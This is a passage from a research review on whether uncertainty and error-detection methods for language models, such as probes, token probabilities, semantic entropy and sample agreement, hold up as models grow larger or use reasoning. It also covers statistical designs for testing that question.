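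The results so far at 70B are encouraging. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe without any medical prompts from HealthBench or any MATH problems, but its AUROC on both was about the same as on LongFact, at 8B and at 70B. The maths result is surprising because the labels covered names, dates and similar details, not reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also report that probes trained on trivia predicted success on other knowledge datasets.

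The training data probably affects how well probes generalize. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 responses from five models, whereas the probes that generalized worst in Cohen and colleagues' study were trained on a single dataset. Answer length also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. In the other direction, the loss was less than 0.05. Obeso and colleagues compared these only at 8B, but they attribute the gap to the data rather than the probe, so it may well exist in larger models.

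### When a larger model reads the answers

Researchers can also fit a probe to the hidden states of a second model that reads the first model's answer, as Tan and colleagues did with their verifier. The second model receives only the text.

To isolate the effect of the reader's size, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the answers the same and changed only the model that read them. Llama 2 13B detected Gemma 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did, and Gemma 7B detected two Llama models' errors better than Gemma 2B did. The researchers attribute this to the larger models' better knowledge of the answers. Such knowledge can matter more than access to the original model's hidden states. On TriviaQA, Gemma 7B detected Llama 2 7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 using Llama's own hidden states.

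Obeso and colleagues extended the comparison to 70B with LoRA probes on five models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models were consistently better, though this may be partly because their adapters also had more parameters. All the probes were worse at detecting errors in text from larger models.

These results help explain why Cohen and colleagues saw almost no effect of size. In an ordinary probe experiment, the same model is both reader and writer. A larger model has more knowledge as a reader, but its remaining errors as a writer are harder to spot, so the two effects partly cancel. When a small model checks a much larger one, the errors are harder to spot but the reader has no additional knowledge to compensate. An 8B reader's AUROC is therefore likely to be lower on a 70B model's answers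 than on an 8B model's.

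## Do post-training and reasoning matter more than parameter count?

The small models in uncertainty studies are usually instruction-tuned and answer fairly directly, while most frontier models write a long chain of thought first. Extrapolating from small models to frontier models therefore involves a change in post-training as well as parameter count, and the two changes can push a score in opposite directions. Researchers separate the two effects by comparing models of equal size with different post-training, or by running the same weights with reasoning on and off.

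### Base models and their post-trained versions

Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 base models with post-trained versions of the same size. Post-training lowered ECE and raised AUROC for token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging in both small and large models. Their main comparison includes only post-trained versions of other model families, so this result comes from Qwen3 alone.

Tao and colleagues' result seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found base models well calibrated and many instruction-tuned models overconfident. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often 50 sampled short answers agreed, whereas Tao and colleagues used a prompt that asks for an explanation, an answer letter, a confidence number and hedging in a fixed format. Base models haven't been trained to follow such a prompt, so one can have sensible probabilities over its answers and still write a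 meaningless number for its confidence. Whether post-training improves calibration therefore depends on how confidence is measured.

### Long outputs with one correct answer

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, introduced SALT, a benchmark of long outputs. A program generates each problem together with its only correct output, so no person or model has to judge the answers. The main results cover six tasks:

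- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of another
- predicting what a Python function returns
- finding every variable whose truth value follows from a set of logical formulas
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement
- listing, in order, all words of a given category in a passage

These tasks have 1,748 problems and 54,797 atoms. An atom is the smallest part of an output that has meaning on its own, such as one matrix entry. It counts as correct only if it is identical to the atom at the same position in the correct output. The researchers measure accuracy as precision, the share of generated atoms that are correct.

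They tested 55 models, 15 of them reasoning models. The open models range from 0.5B to 358B parameters, and the closed ones, whose sizes are unknown, include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same architecture and size.

In relative terms, reasoning improved precision by 78.2% and ECE by 60.8%, but made AUROC 23.3% worse. With these changes, a model with a precision of 0.40, an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.70 would end up at 0.71, 0.12 and 0.54. It would make far fewer mistakes, but its confidence scores would separate right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

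The appendix gives much smaller median changes for reasoning models, about 16% for ECE and 5% for AUROC, with nearly the same gain in precision. With a 5% drop, AUROC in the example would fall only to 0.67. Amit and colleagues do not explain why the figures differ, so the direction of the effect on AUROC is better established than its size. Prompting an instruction-tuned model to work step by step lowered AUROC by about 2%, and switching to a reasoning model with the same prompt brought the total drop to about 11.6%.

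Part of the drop may come from the scoring. If a model leaves out one DNA letter, every later letter moves up one place and most count as wrong, even if the model copied them correctly and was justifiably confident. The researchers confirmed that such shifts occur, particularly in the logic task. If reasoning removes most other mistakes, shifted outputs could make up more of the remaining errors, which alone would lower AUROC.

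Mistakes also lead to further mistakes. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Reasoning models were no more resilient than instruction-tuned ones. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers edited the models' own partial outputs in the DNA task. Corrupting correct atoms hurt more than fixing wrong ones helped.

### Why calibration improved

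Reasoning seems to improve calibration by improving accuracy. Amit and colleagues found that reasoning lowered ECE by 0.082 overall. They split this into an effect through precision, which lowered ECE by about 0.10, and a direct effect, which was close to zero.

Precision and ECE were still linked after the researchers controlled for parameter count, but the direction of the link differed between models below and above a precision of 0.6. Among the 34 models below 0.6, more precise models were better calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between precision and ECE. Among the 16 models above it, more precise models were worse calibrated, with a correlation of +0.84. Someone who extended the trend from weak small models to an accurate frontier model would therefore predict the wrong relationship between precision and calibration.

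This reversal also weakens the claim that reasoning has no direct effect, because the analysis fitted straight lines to a V-shaped relationship. When the researchers fitted a line to the non-reasoning models alone, the ECE of nine reasoning models averaged 0.039 above it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Before computing SALT's ECE figures, Amit and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores with a correction fitted separately to each model, task and prompt. So the figures also don't show whether an uncorrected score can be trusted, or whether a correction fitted to an 8B model would still fit a larger one.

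### Token probabilities against stated confidence

SALT also compares eight measures based on token probabilities with two ways of asking the model for its confidence, a stated number and P(True). The token-probability measures were significantly better at both calibration and discrimination. The sum of the log probabilities of an atom's tokens was best for ranking atoms, and the highest token probability in the atom was best for calibration by a tiny margin.

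Tao and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 3.1 and several Qwen3 models, where the stated number had a higher AUROC than token probabilities did. A likely reason is that their token-probability score covers the whole response, including the explanation, while SALT's covers only the atom or line in question. SALT's correct outputs also have only one wording, so a model cannot split its probability between phrasings. Ordinary prose allows many phrasings, which may reduce the lead of token probabilities. SALT did not test hedging, which was the best of the three signals Tao and colleagues compared.

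Even the best measures performed poorly on single atoms. When the researchers ranked only the atoms within one answer, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Confidence worked better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix.

The ranking of probability measures on SALT was fairly similar to the ranking on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. With SALT scored by line, the rank correlations were 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with the ranking on MMLU-Pro was weak, so the choice of measure depends on the task even when the models stay the same.

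### Reasoning switched on and off in the same weights

Two models of equal size can differ in training. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test of reasoning because a setting in the prompt template turns the reasoning chain on or off while the weights stay the same. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi ran Qwen3 8B and 32B in both modes and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from five benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME and AMC, which have maths problems with free numerical answers; GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options; and a set of 300 questions from MMLU-Pro.

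Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers were with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them 12 and two of them 15, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4. The index is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same. The figures below are averages over problems with at least two wrong answers.

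| Benchmark | Accuracy, 8B off | Accuracy, 8B on | Accuracy, 32B off | Accuracy, 32B on | Index, 8B off | Index, 8B on | Index, 32B off | Index, 32B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84% | 96% | 86% | 96% | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 19% | 72% | 23% | 76% | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 64% | 90% | 64% | 93% | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 63% | 57% | 69% | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
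| MMLU-Pro | 76% | 83% | 81% | 87% | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise by chance once in 1,024 times. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights. Four of the ten individual 95% intervals also include zero, so the main evidence is the consistency across benchmarks.

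Reasoning also changes which problems the average covers, because the model makes fewer mistakes. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough problems, by a median of 0.124.

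For these two models, reasoning mattered more than a fourfold increase in size. On every benchmark, the 8B model with reasoning on was more accurate than the 32B model with reasoning off. Going from 8B to 32B with reasoning off changed the index by a median of 0.045, about a third of the effect of switching reasoning on.

More similar errors should make majority voting less useful, because a vote can discard wrong answers only if they are scattered. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting raised accuracy by about as much with reasoning as without it. Across eight models of 7B to 32B, five benchmarks and seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for multiple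 tests.

The switch shows how a reasoning chain affects the model when it answers, but it can't show the effect of training a model to reason, because both modes use weights that already have that training.

### Does the collision index change with size?

With reasoning off, the index was lower at 32B than at 8B on all five benchmarks, but with reasoning on, it was lower on three and higher on AMC and MMLU-Pro. The decreases seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors persisted in larger models while other errors became rarer. If most of a larger model's errors are self-consistent, its wrong answers should coincide more often.

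The two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted short factual questions on which every answer had the same wrong meaning. Althoubi's index also includes problems a model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong, and averages over them instead of counting them.

The 8B and 32B models also get different problems wrong. Suppose a small model has an index of 0.8 on 60 problems and 0.3 on another 40, for an average of 0.60. If a larger model solves 30 of the 60 and behaves the same on the other 70 problems, its average over those 70 is 0.51. The average falls even though the wrong answers on each remaining problem are as alike as before.

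On the restricted sets, where both modes of a model had at least two wrong answers, the order of the sizes reverses on two benchmarks. With reasoning off, the index rises from 0.642 at 8B to 0.649 at 32B on GPQA-Diamond, and from 0.620 to 0.678 on MMLU-Pro. These sets still differ between the two sizes, so the comparison is inconclusive. A fair test would use only problems that both sizes get wrong.

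The drop in the index with size in Qwen3 is not a general rule. Althoubi also tested Gemma 3 at 12B and 27B, which had no reasoning training, and the reasoning models Olmo 3 Think at 7B and 32B. In both families, the larger model had the higher index on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. On MATH-500, the index rose from 0.408 to 0.441 in Gemma and from 0.480 to 0.707 in Olmo.

Reasoning had a more consistent effect across families. On MATH-500, the four reasoning models had indices from 0.480 to 0.707 and the other four had indices from 0.297 to 0.441, so even the 7B reasoning model had a higher index than the 32B model with reasoning off. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings.

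### A signal that changes direction

Althoubi also fitted a linear combination of six signals, including the log probability of the answer tokens, to predict correctness on MATH-500. A positive weight on this log probability means that a more probable answer is more likely to be right when the other five signals are held fixed.

| Model | Weight, reasoning off | Weight, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
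| Qwen3 8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

When answer probability was combined with other signals to predict correctness, its weight in the 8B model was positive with reasoning off and negative with reasoning on. At 32B, the weight was negative in both modes, though close to zero with reasoning off. A rule learned from the 8B model without reasoning would have given answer probability the wrong sign in the other three cases. The evidence is limited because each weight comes from a single fit with no uncertainty interval. A signal with a negative weight in a combination can also still predict correctness when used alone.

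Althoubi's explanation is that the model settles on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the answer down. The answer's probability then reflects how firmly the model has committed to it rather than how likely it is to be right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found similar commitment in Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model that wrote out its working. Bahuguna sampled 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question and measured the gap in log probability between the chosen letter and the next most likely option. Even among answers that disagreed with the most common one, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter at least 700 million times as probable as the next option.

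Across questions, right answers were still more likely than wrong ones to have a gap above 10 nats, by 5.9 percentage points. Among answers to the same question, Bahuguna found no clear difference. A token-probability result from one-word answers may therefore not hold when a model of any size works through the problem first.

Changing the model family can do as much damage to a fitted score. When Althoubi applied a combination fitted to Gemma 3 to Olmo 3's answers, it ranked them almost as well as Olmo's own combination did (AUROC 0.837 versus 0.870), but it was much less well calibrated (ECE 0.343 versus 0.097).

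### Does reasoning help or harm discrimination?

Tao and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration markedly and AUROC modestly, and cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. SALT showed a lower AUROC with reasoning, and so did the fixed-weights experiment when it used agreement between samples as the signal. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task and scoring | Signal | Models compared | AUROC with reasoning |
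|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, one option letter per question | Token probabilities of the whole response, stated number, hedging | All reasoning models against all others; Qwen3 in both modes | Modestly higher |
| Amit and colleagues | Long outputs, exact match of each part | Mainly token probabilities of each part of the final answer | Pairs of equal size | Lower by 5% to 23% |
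| Althoubi | Maths and multiple-choice exams, exact match | Agreement among eight answers | The same weights in both modes | Lower by 0.02 to 0.06 |

Tao and colleagues' averages for reasoning and non-reasoning models come from different sets of models, so some of the reasoning models' gain may come from their being newer or larger. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that Qwen3's uncertainty estimates improved when they switched reasoning on.

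The choice of benchmark also cannot explain the whole disagreement. On the MMLU-Pro questions in the fixed-weights experiment, reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.852 to 0.723 at 8B and from 0.868 to 0.771 at 32B. At 8B, the 95% intervals with and without reasoning do not overlap, although according to the paper's text no single benchmark separates the two modes. On GPQA-Diamond, reasoning made almost no difference.

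Multiple-choice scoring adds a further complication, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck, and its confidence cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi derives the highest possible AUROC for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a correct guess is c, it knows a share K of the answers, and the ceiling follows from K:

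K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

highest AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

The first term covers correct answers that were not guesses, which can all rank above the model's errors. The second covers lucky guesses, which rank above an error only half the time. On GPQA-Diamond, reasoning made Qwen3 8B more accurate, and that alone raised this ceiling from 0.838 to 0.902. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ceiling rose only from 0.982 to 0.989, so fewer lucky guesses explain little of the gain that Tao and colleagues found on that benchmark.

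The most plausible explanation is that reasoning affects each uncertainty signal differently. A model gives its confidence score and hedges its answer after it has reasoned, so both can reflect doubts that came up during the reasoning. Agreement between samples becomes less reliable when reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, and the probability of the final answer is less informative once the reasoning has settled on that answer. No study has yet tested all of these signals on the same questions with and without reasoning, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

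The fixed-weights experiment also shows how an ordinary comparison of a small model with a frontier model can mislead. These are the AUROCs of agreement between samples, pooled over the four benchmarks other than MATH-500:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.893 | 0.830 |

The larger model did better by about 0.025 both with and without reasoning. But a researcher who compared the 8B model without reasoning to the 32B model with it would see a drop of 0.039, because the loss from reasoning, about 0.063, is larger than the gain from size. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that sampling works less well in larger models.

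Agreement had a lower AUROC with reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks, and when Althoubi averaged over all eight models, the reasoning models were very slightly ahead.

### Mixture-of-experts designs and compressed weights

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, while most 7B to 9B models are dense. Tao and colleagues offer one close comparison of the two designs, between the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 30B and the dense Qwen3 32B. The 30B model did better on the three single-answer signals but not on agreement between samples.

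According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba used distillation to post-train the 30B model but not the 32B model, so the difference in AUROC could come from post-training rather than architecture.

Quantization matters less than reasoning. It usually changed scores by less than 5%, while switching reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement on MMLU-Pro by 15% in the 8B model. When comparing a full-precision 8B model with a compressed 70B one, a difference in reasoning is therefore a bigger concern than the compression. The quantization results come mainly from token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging, so they are weak evidence about probes, which read the hidden states that compression alters directly.

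## How can transfer be tested when large models are costly or closed?

Testing whether a 7B result holds at 70B requires models that differ only in size, with the same developer, post-training, use of reasoning and numerical precision. It also requires enough wrong answers from the larger model, which is often the harder requirement to meet.

### A design for one research group

Suppose a group has measured the AUROC of semantic entropy in a 7B model and believes it will be much the same in a larger one. It could test this as follows:

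1. Before running any larger model, write down the claim and the result that would refute it. The group might predict that AUROC at 72B will be within 0.05 of its value at 7B.
2. Choose at least four sizes from one family. Qwen2.5 has seven, from 0.5B to 72B.
3. Give every size the same post-training.
4. Use the same questions, prompt, precision, sampling temperature and grader throughout.
5. Refit thresholds, temperatures and layer choices at each size, on separate questions.
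6. Report AUROC, ECE, accuracy and average confidence separately, with the number and share of self-consistent errors.
7. Fit a trend to the smaller sizes, record its prediction for the largest, and only then run the largest.

The criterion in step 1 depends on which of the five kinds of transfer claim the group is testing. For a claim about ranking, for example, the criterion must include a minimum lead of one method over another.

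Step 3 may rule out the developer's own chat models, because some developers post-train their large and small models differently. The group can instead fine-tune base models of each size on the same data. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed entropy and log loss more in larger Qwen2.5 models, but this pattern did not hold across model families. A trend measured in base models may therefore differ after post-training.

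In step 5, the group should also report the result of copying the 7B settings unchanged. Comparing this with the refitted result shows what a user would lose by skipping the refit. In step 6, average confidence shows whether a lower ECE comes from better-judged confidence or only from higher accuracy.

### How many wrong answers the test needs

The precision of an AUROC depends heavily on the number of wrong answers when these are rare. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a common approximation, gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error that comes from testing on a limited sample:

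SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wc)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

A is the AUROC, w is the number of wrong answers, and c is the number of correct ones. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both have lower confidence than one random correct answer. Q₂ estimates the chance that one random wrong answer has lower confidence than two random correct ones.

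With 1,000 questions and an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. If an 8B model gets 300 questions wrong, the standard error is 0.018. If a 70B model gets only 50 wrong, it is 0.041. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.018² + 0.041², or 0.044. The group can therefore distinguish the two AUROCs at the 95% level only if they differ by more than 1.96 × 0.044, or about 0.09.

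Even if the true difference were 0.09, the test would miss it about half the time. The true difference has to be about 0.12 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The linear probes of Obeso and colleagues differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 between the 8B and 70B models, which is far too little for a test of this size to detect reliably.

More questions help, as this table shows for the same AUROC and error rates:

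| Questions | Errors, 8B | Errors, 70B | Standard error, 8B | Standard error, 70B | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 1,800 | 300 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.04 |

To support the prediction in step 1, the whole 95% interval for the difference must lie between −0.05 and 0.05, because failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the result transfers. With 1,000 questions the interval extends 0.09 in each direction, which is too wide to fit in that range, but with 6,000 questions it can fit.

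The number of errors the large model makes also limits the test of the held-back prediction. Suppose the group measures AUROC at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B, each with a standard error of 0.018, fits a straight line against the logarithm of model size, and extends it to 72B. The predicted value has a standard error of only 0.022. But if the 72B model makes 50 errors, its measured AUROC would have to differ from the prediction by about 0.09 to refute it.

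Because models of every size answer the same questions, their AUROCs are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the threshold with 1,000 questions falls from 0.087 to 0.077. The group can account for this with a paired bootstrap, which randomly resamples the questions many times, allowing repeats, and recomputes both AUROCs each time.

Repeated sampling adds noise that pairing does not remove. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. They ran the 1B and 12B Gemma 3 models twice on the same 250 maths problems, with the same settings but fresh samples. The AUROC for finding the small model's mistakes was 0.871 in one run and 0.862 in the other. For predicting whether the larger model would correct a mistake, it was 0.734 and 0.682.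 They estimated that AUROC usually varies by about 0.04 between runs. In an earlier test, their AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.63 on 15 questions to 0.50 to 0.53 on 100 questions.

### Why harder questions are not a simple solution

If a 70B model makes too few errors, a researcher may want to give it a harder exam than the 8B model. Suppose the 8B model has an AUROC of 0.80 on the easier exam and the 70B model has 0.72 on the harder one. The difference may be due to the exam rather than model size, because the 8B model might also have scored 0.72 on the harder exam. Testoni and Calixto found that a single model's AUROC varied widely between medical specialties.

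Giving both exams to both models lets the group compare model sizes on the same exam and exams at the same model size. A single large pool of questions with a wide range of difficulty also works, as long as every model answers all of them. Choosing questions because the 70B model failed them would bias the comparison by over-representing that model's weaknesses. Keeping only the questions on which all models agree, as Hager and colleagues did, also makes the sample unrepresentative.

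A signal may also predict errors only because it tracks how hard each question is. On synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected a small model's mistakes with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple rule based on the number of digits and operations scored 0.839 and 0.830 without running a model. On the 250 maths problems, semantic entropy was clearly better than difficulty, at 0.871 against 0.649, even though the difficulty measure counted the calculation steps in the reference solution.

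A test of transfer should include, at every model size, a baseline that predicts errors from problem length alone. If a larger model fails only on the longest problems, this baseline will separate its errors well, and an uncertainty signal that correlates with length will improve too. The signal's margin over the baseline is then more informative than its AUROC.

### Answer length and the grader

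A grader, either a program or another model, marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the grader's mistakes can favour some uncertainty signals over others. They tested eight methods on four instruction-tuned 7B models and four question sets, changing only the grader.

One common grader, ROUGE-L F1, measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer. A correct full sentence scores lower than a correct single word because the extra words don't match. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length. Long correct answers therefore tend to have low confidence, and the grader tends to wrongly reject them, which makes the confidence signal look better than it is.

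Answer length was a competitive uncertainty signal when the graders were based on shared wording, but it ranked last when the grader was a language model. Four people also judged 450 answers, and the model grader agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 to 0.85 between the model and each person and 0.83 to 0.86 between people. ROUGE-L F1 with a cutoff of 0.5, which several UQ papers have used, had a kappa of 0.

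Santilli and colleagues did not compare model sizes, but the same grading fault could look like an effect of size if larger models write longer or shorter answers. In an invented example, a signal gives short answers high confidence and long answers low confidence, regardless of whether they are correct. A small model writes only short answers, so the signal's AUROC is 0.5. A larger model writes 50 short and 50 long answers, with 35 correct in each group, so the true AUROC is also 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 14 of the 35 correct long answers, the measured AUROC is 0.64.

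To guard against this, the group can require short answers in a fixed format, report average answer length by model size, and include length as a baseline signal. People should also check the model grader's judgments on answers from every size. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model for grading and for the uncertainty method, because the two could then make related mistakes.

### Label noise when few errors remain

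Random grading mistakes, unrelated to the signal, pull AUROC towards 0.5. The equation that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(t + u − 1)

A is the true AUROC, t is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and u is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong.

Suppose the grader gets 2% of all labels wrong and the true AUROC is 0.75 at both sizes. On 1,000 questions, the results are:

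| Model | True errors | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually correct | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 300 | 308 | 14 | 0.74 |
| 70B | 50 | 68 | 19 | 0.68 |

The grader is equally reliable for both models, but more than a quarter of the larger model's answers that it marks wrong are correct. These grading mistakes create a false drop of about 0.06, and they could equally hide a real improvement of that size.

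Santilli and colleagues point out that random mistakes do not, on average, change the ranking of methods. This holds when the methods score the same answers, but not when comparing model sizes, because t and u depend on how many errors each model makes. The most efficient remedy is for people to recheck every answer marked wrong, which in this example means 68 answers at 70B and 308 at 8B. The group should apply the same rule at both sizes.

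### Scaling laws for uncertainty

If uncertainty followed a reliable law across model sizes, researchers could predict the largest model instead of running it. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, looked for such laws in a study first posted in 2025. They used methods that produce several versions of a network and compare their predictions:

- Deep ensembles train 5 or 10 networks from different random starting points.
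- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network at each prediction.
- Laplace approximation, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo are Bayesian methods, which estimate a range of plausible parameter values and sample from it.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty, attributed to noise in the data, is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two and measures how much the predictions disagree. If one prediction gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.325 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.368.

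The researchers found that average uncertainty often followed a power law, U ∝ N^γ, where N is the number of training examples. For simple statistical models, theory predicts γ = −1 for epistemic uncertainty. In deep networks, the exponent varied with the method and training settings. With one optimizer, epistemic uncertainty even rose as the training set grew.

Most of these experiments varied the amount of data. The few that varied model size used image classifiers, and the direction of the trend depended on the network and method:

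| Networks | Method | Epistemic uncertainty in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 11.7M to 60.2M parameters | Variational inference | Higher |
| The same ResNets | Monte Carlo dropout | Little change |
| Vision Transformers | Monte Carlo dropout | Slightly lower |

The evidence from language models is limited. Rosso and colleagues found that uncertainty followed power laws in the amount of data for a two-layer GPT-2 trained on modular addition. But uncertainty showed no trend when they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained model with 2.7B parameters, on increasing amounts of data. They suspect that Phi-2's vast pretraining had already saturated the measure. They also write that the power-law exponents "vary unpredictably with design choices", so an exponent from one set-up cannot simply be applied to another.

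Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement between language models of the same size and found that it shrank in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. For pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, γ was 0.118. If that law held from 8B to 70B, disagreement between 70B models would be 77% of that between 8B models.

Disagreement between models misses any error they all share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that this shared error shrinks faster with model size than the part that disagreement reveals, so disagreement captures a growing fraction of the total. The estimate depends on how much of the loss is irreducible, which nobody knows exactly. It also concerns next-token loss averaged over text, so it does not predict whether disagreement will flag a wrong answer to a question.

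Such ensembles are also hard to build at 70B, because few groups can pretrain a model of that size several times. Ensembles whose members share some of their training need less compute, but they lose much of the disagreement. In small models trained by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, copies that shared the first half of their training lost about 63% of the disagreement. LoRA adapters trained on one late checkpoint disagreed two to four times less than fully trained copies from that checkpoint.

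*The Origins of Stochasticity* also reports a scaling law in which average output uncertainty falls as models grow, and concludes that larger models tend to be better calibrated. Falling uncertainty alone does not support that conclusion, because uncertainty also falls when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. To replace a test at 70B, a scaling law would have to describe AUROC or ECE on post-trained models' answers to questions, and correctly predict the result at a model size left out of the fit.

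### What outsiders can test on closed models

Researchers can test stated confidence, hedging and agreement between samples on any closed model that returns text. They can test answer probability only if the model also returns token probabilities. To use probes, they need to run the closed model's answers through an open model.

Tests on a closed model can show whether a method works on that model, which may be all a user needs. They cannot isolate the effect of size, because outsiders usually don't know the parameter count or whether a developer's smaller and larger models had the same training. If the provider doesn't let users set the temperature or turn reasoning off, researchers can't keep those settings the same across models either. Researchers should record the exact model version and date, since a provider may replace a model without changing its name.

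### A cheap minimum at 70B

A group that cannot afford to test four model sizes can still run one replication on a 70B model from the same family, as Zhou and colleagues did for intermediate layers. It could draw 500 questions at random from the original set before checking which ones the small model got wrong. At 4-bit precision, the 70B model fits on one 80 GB GPU. The group should rerun the 8B model at 4 bits on the same 500 questions so that both models are tested at the same precision.

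For sampling methods, five samples per question may be enough. Pishehvar and colleagues tested Gemma 3 1B and measured AUROCs of 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. One greedy answer and five samples for each of 500 questions make 3,000 answers. Generating them with a 70B model takes about as much computation as generating 26,000 answers of the same length with an 8B model. A fair comparison between the two sizes needs the same number of samples per question from each, because five answers agree by chance more often than ten.

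If the 8B model gets 30% of the questions wrong and the 70B model 15%, the group has 150 errors from the 8B model and 75 from the 70B. At an AUROC of 0.75, the group could detect a difference of about 0.08. That is too coarse to confirm that a score has stayed the same, but enough to detect a method that has dropped to near chance. The group should publish the 70B result with its interval, even a wide one, so that others can combine it with their own replications.
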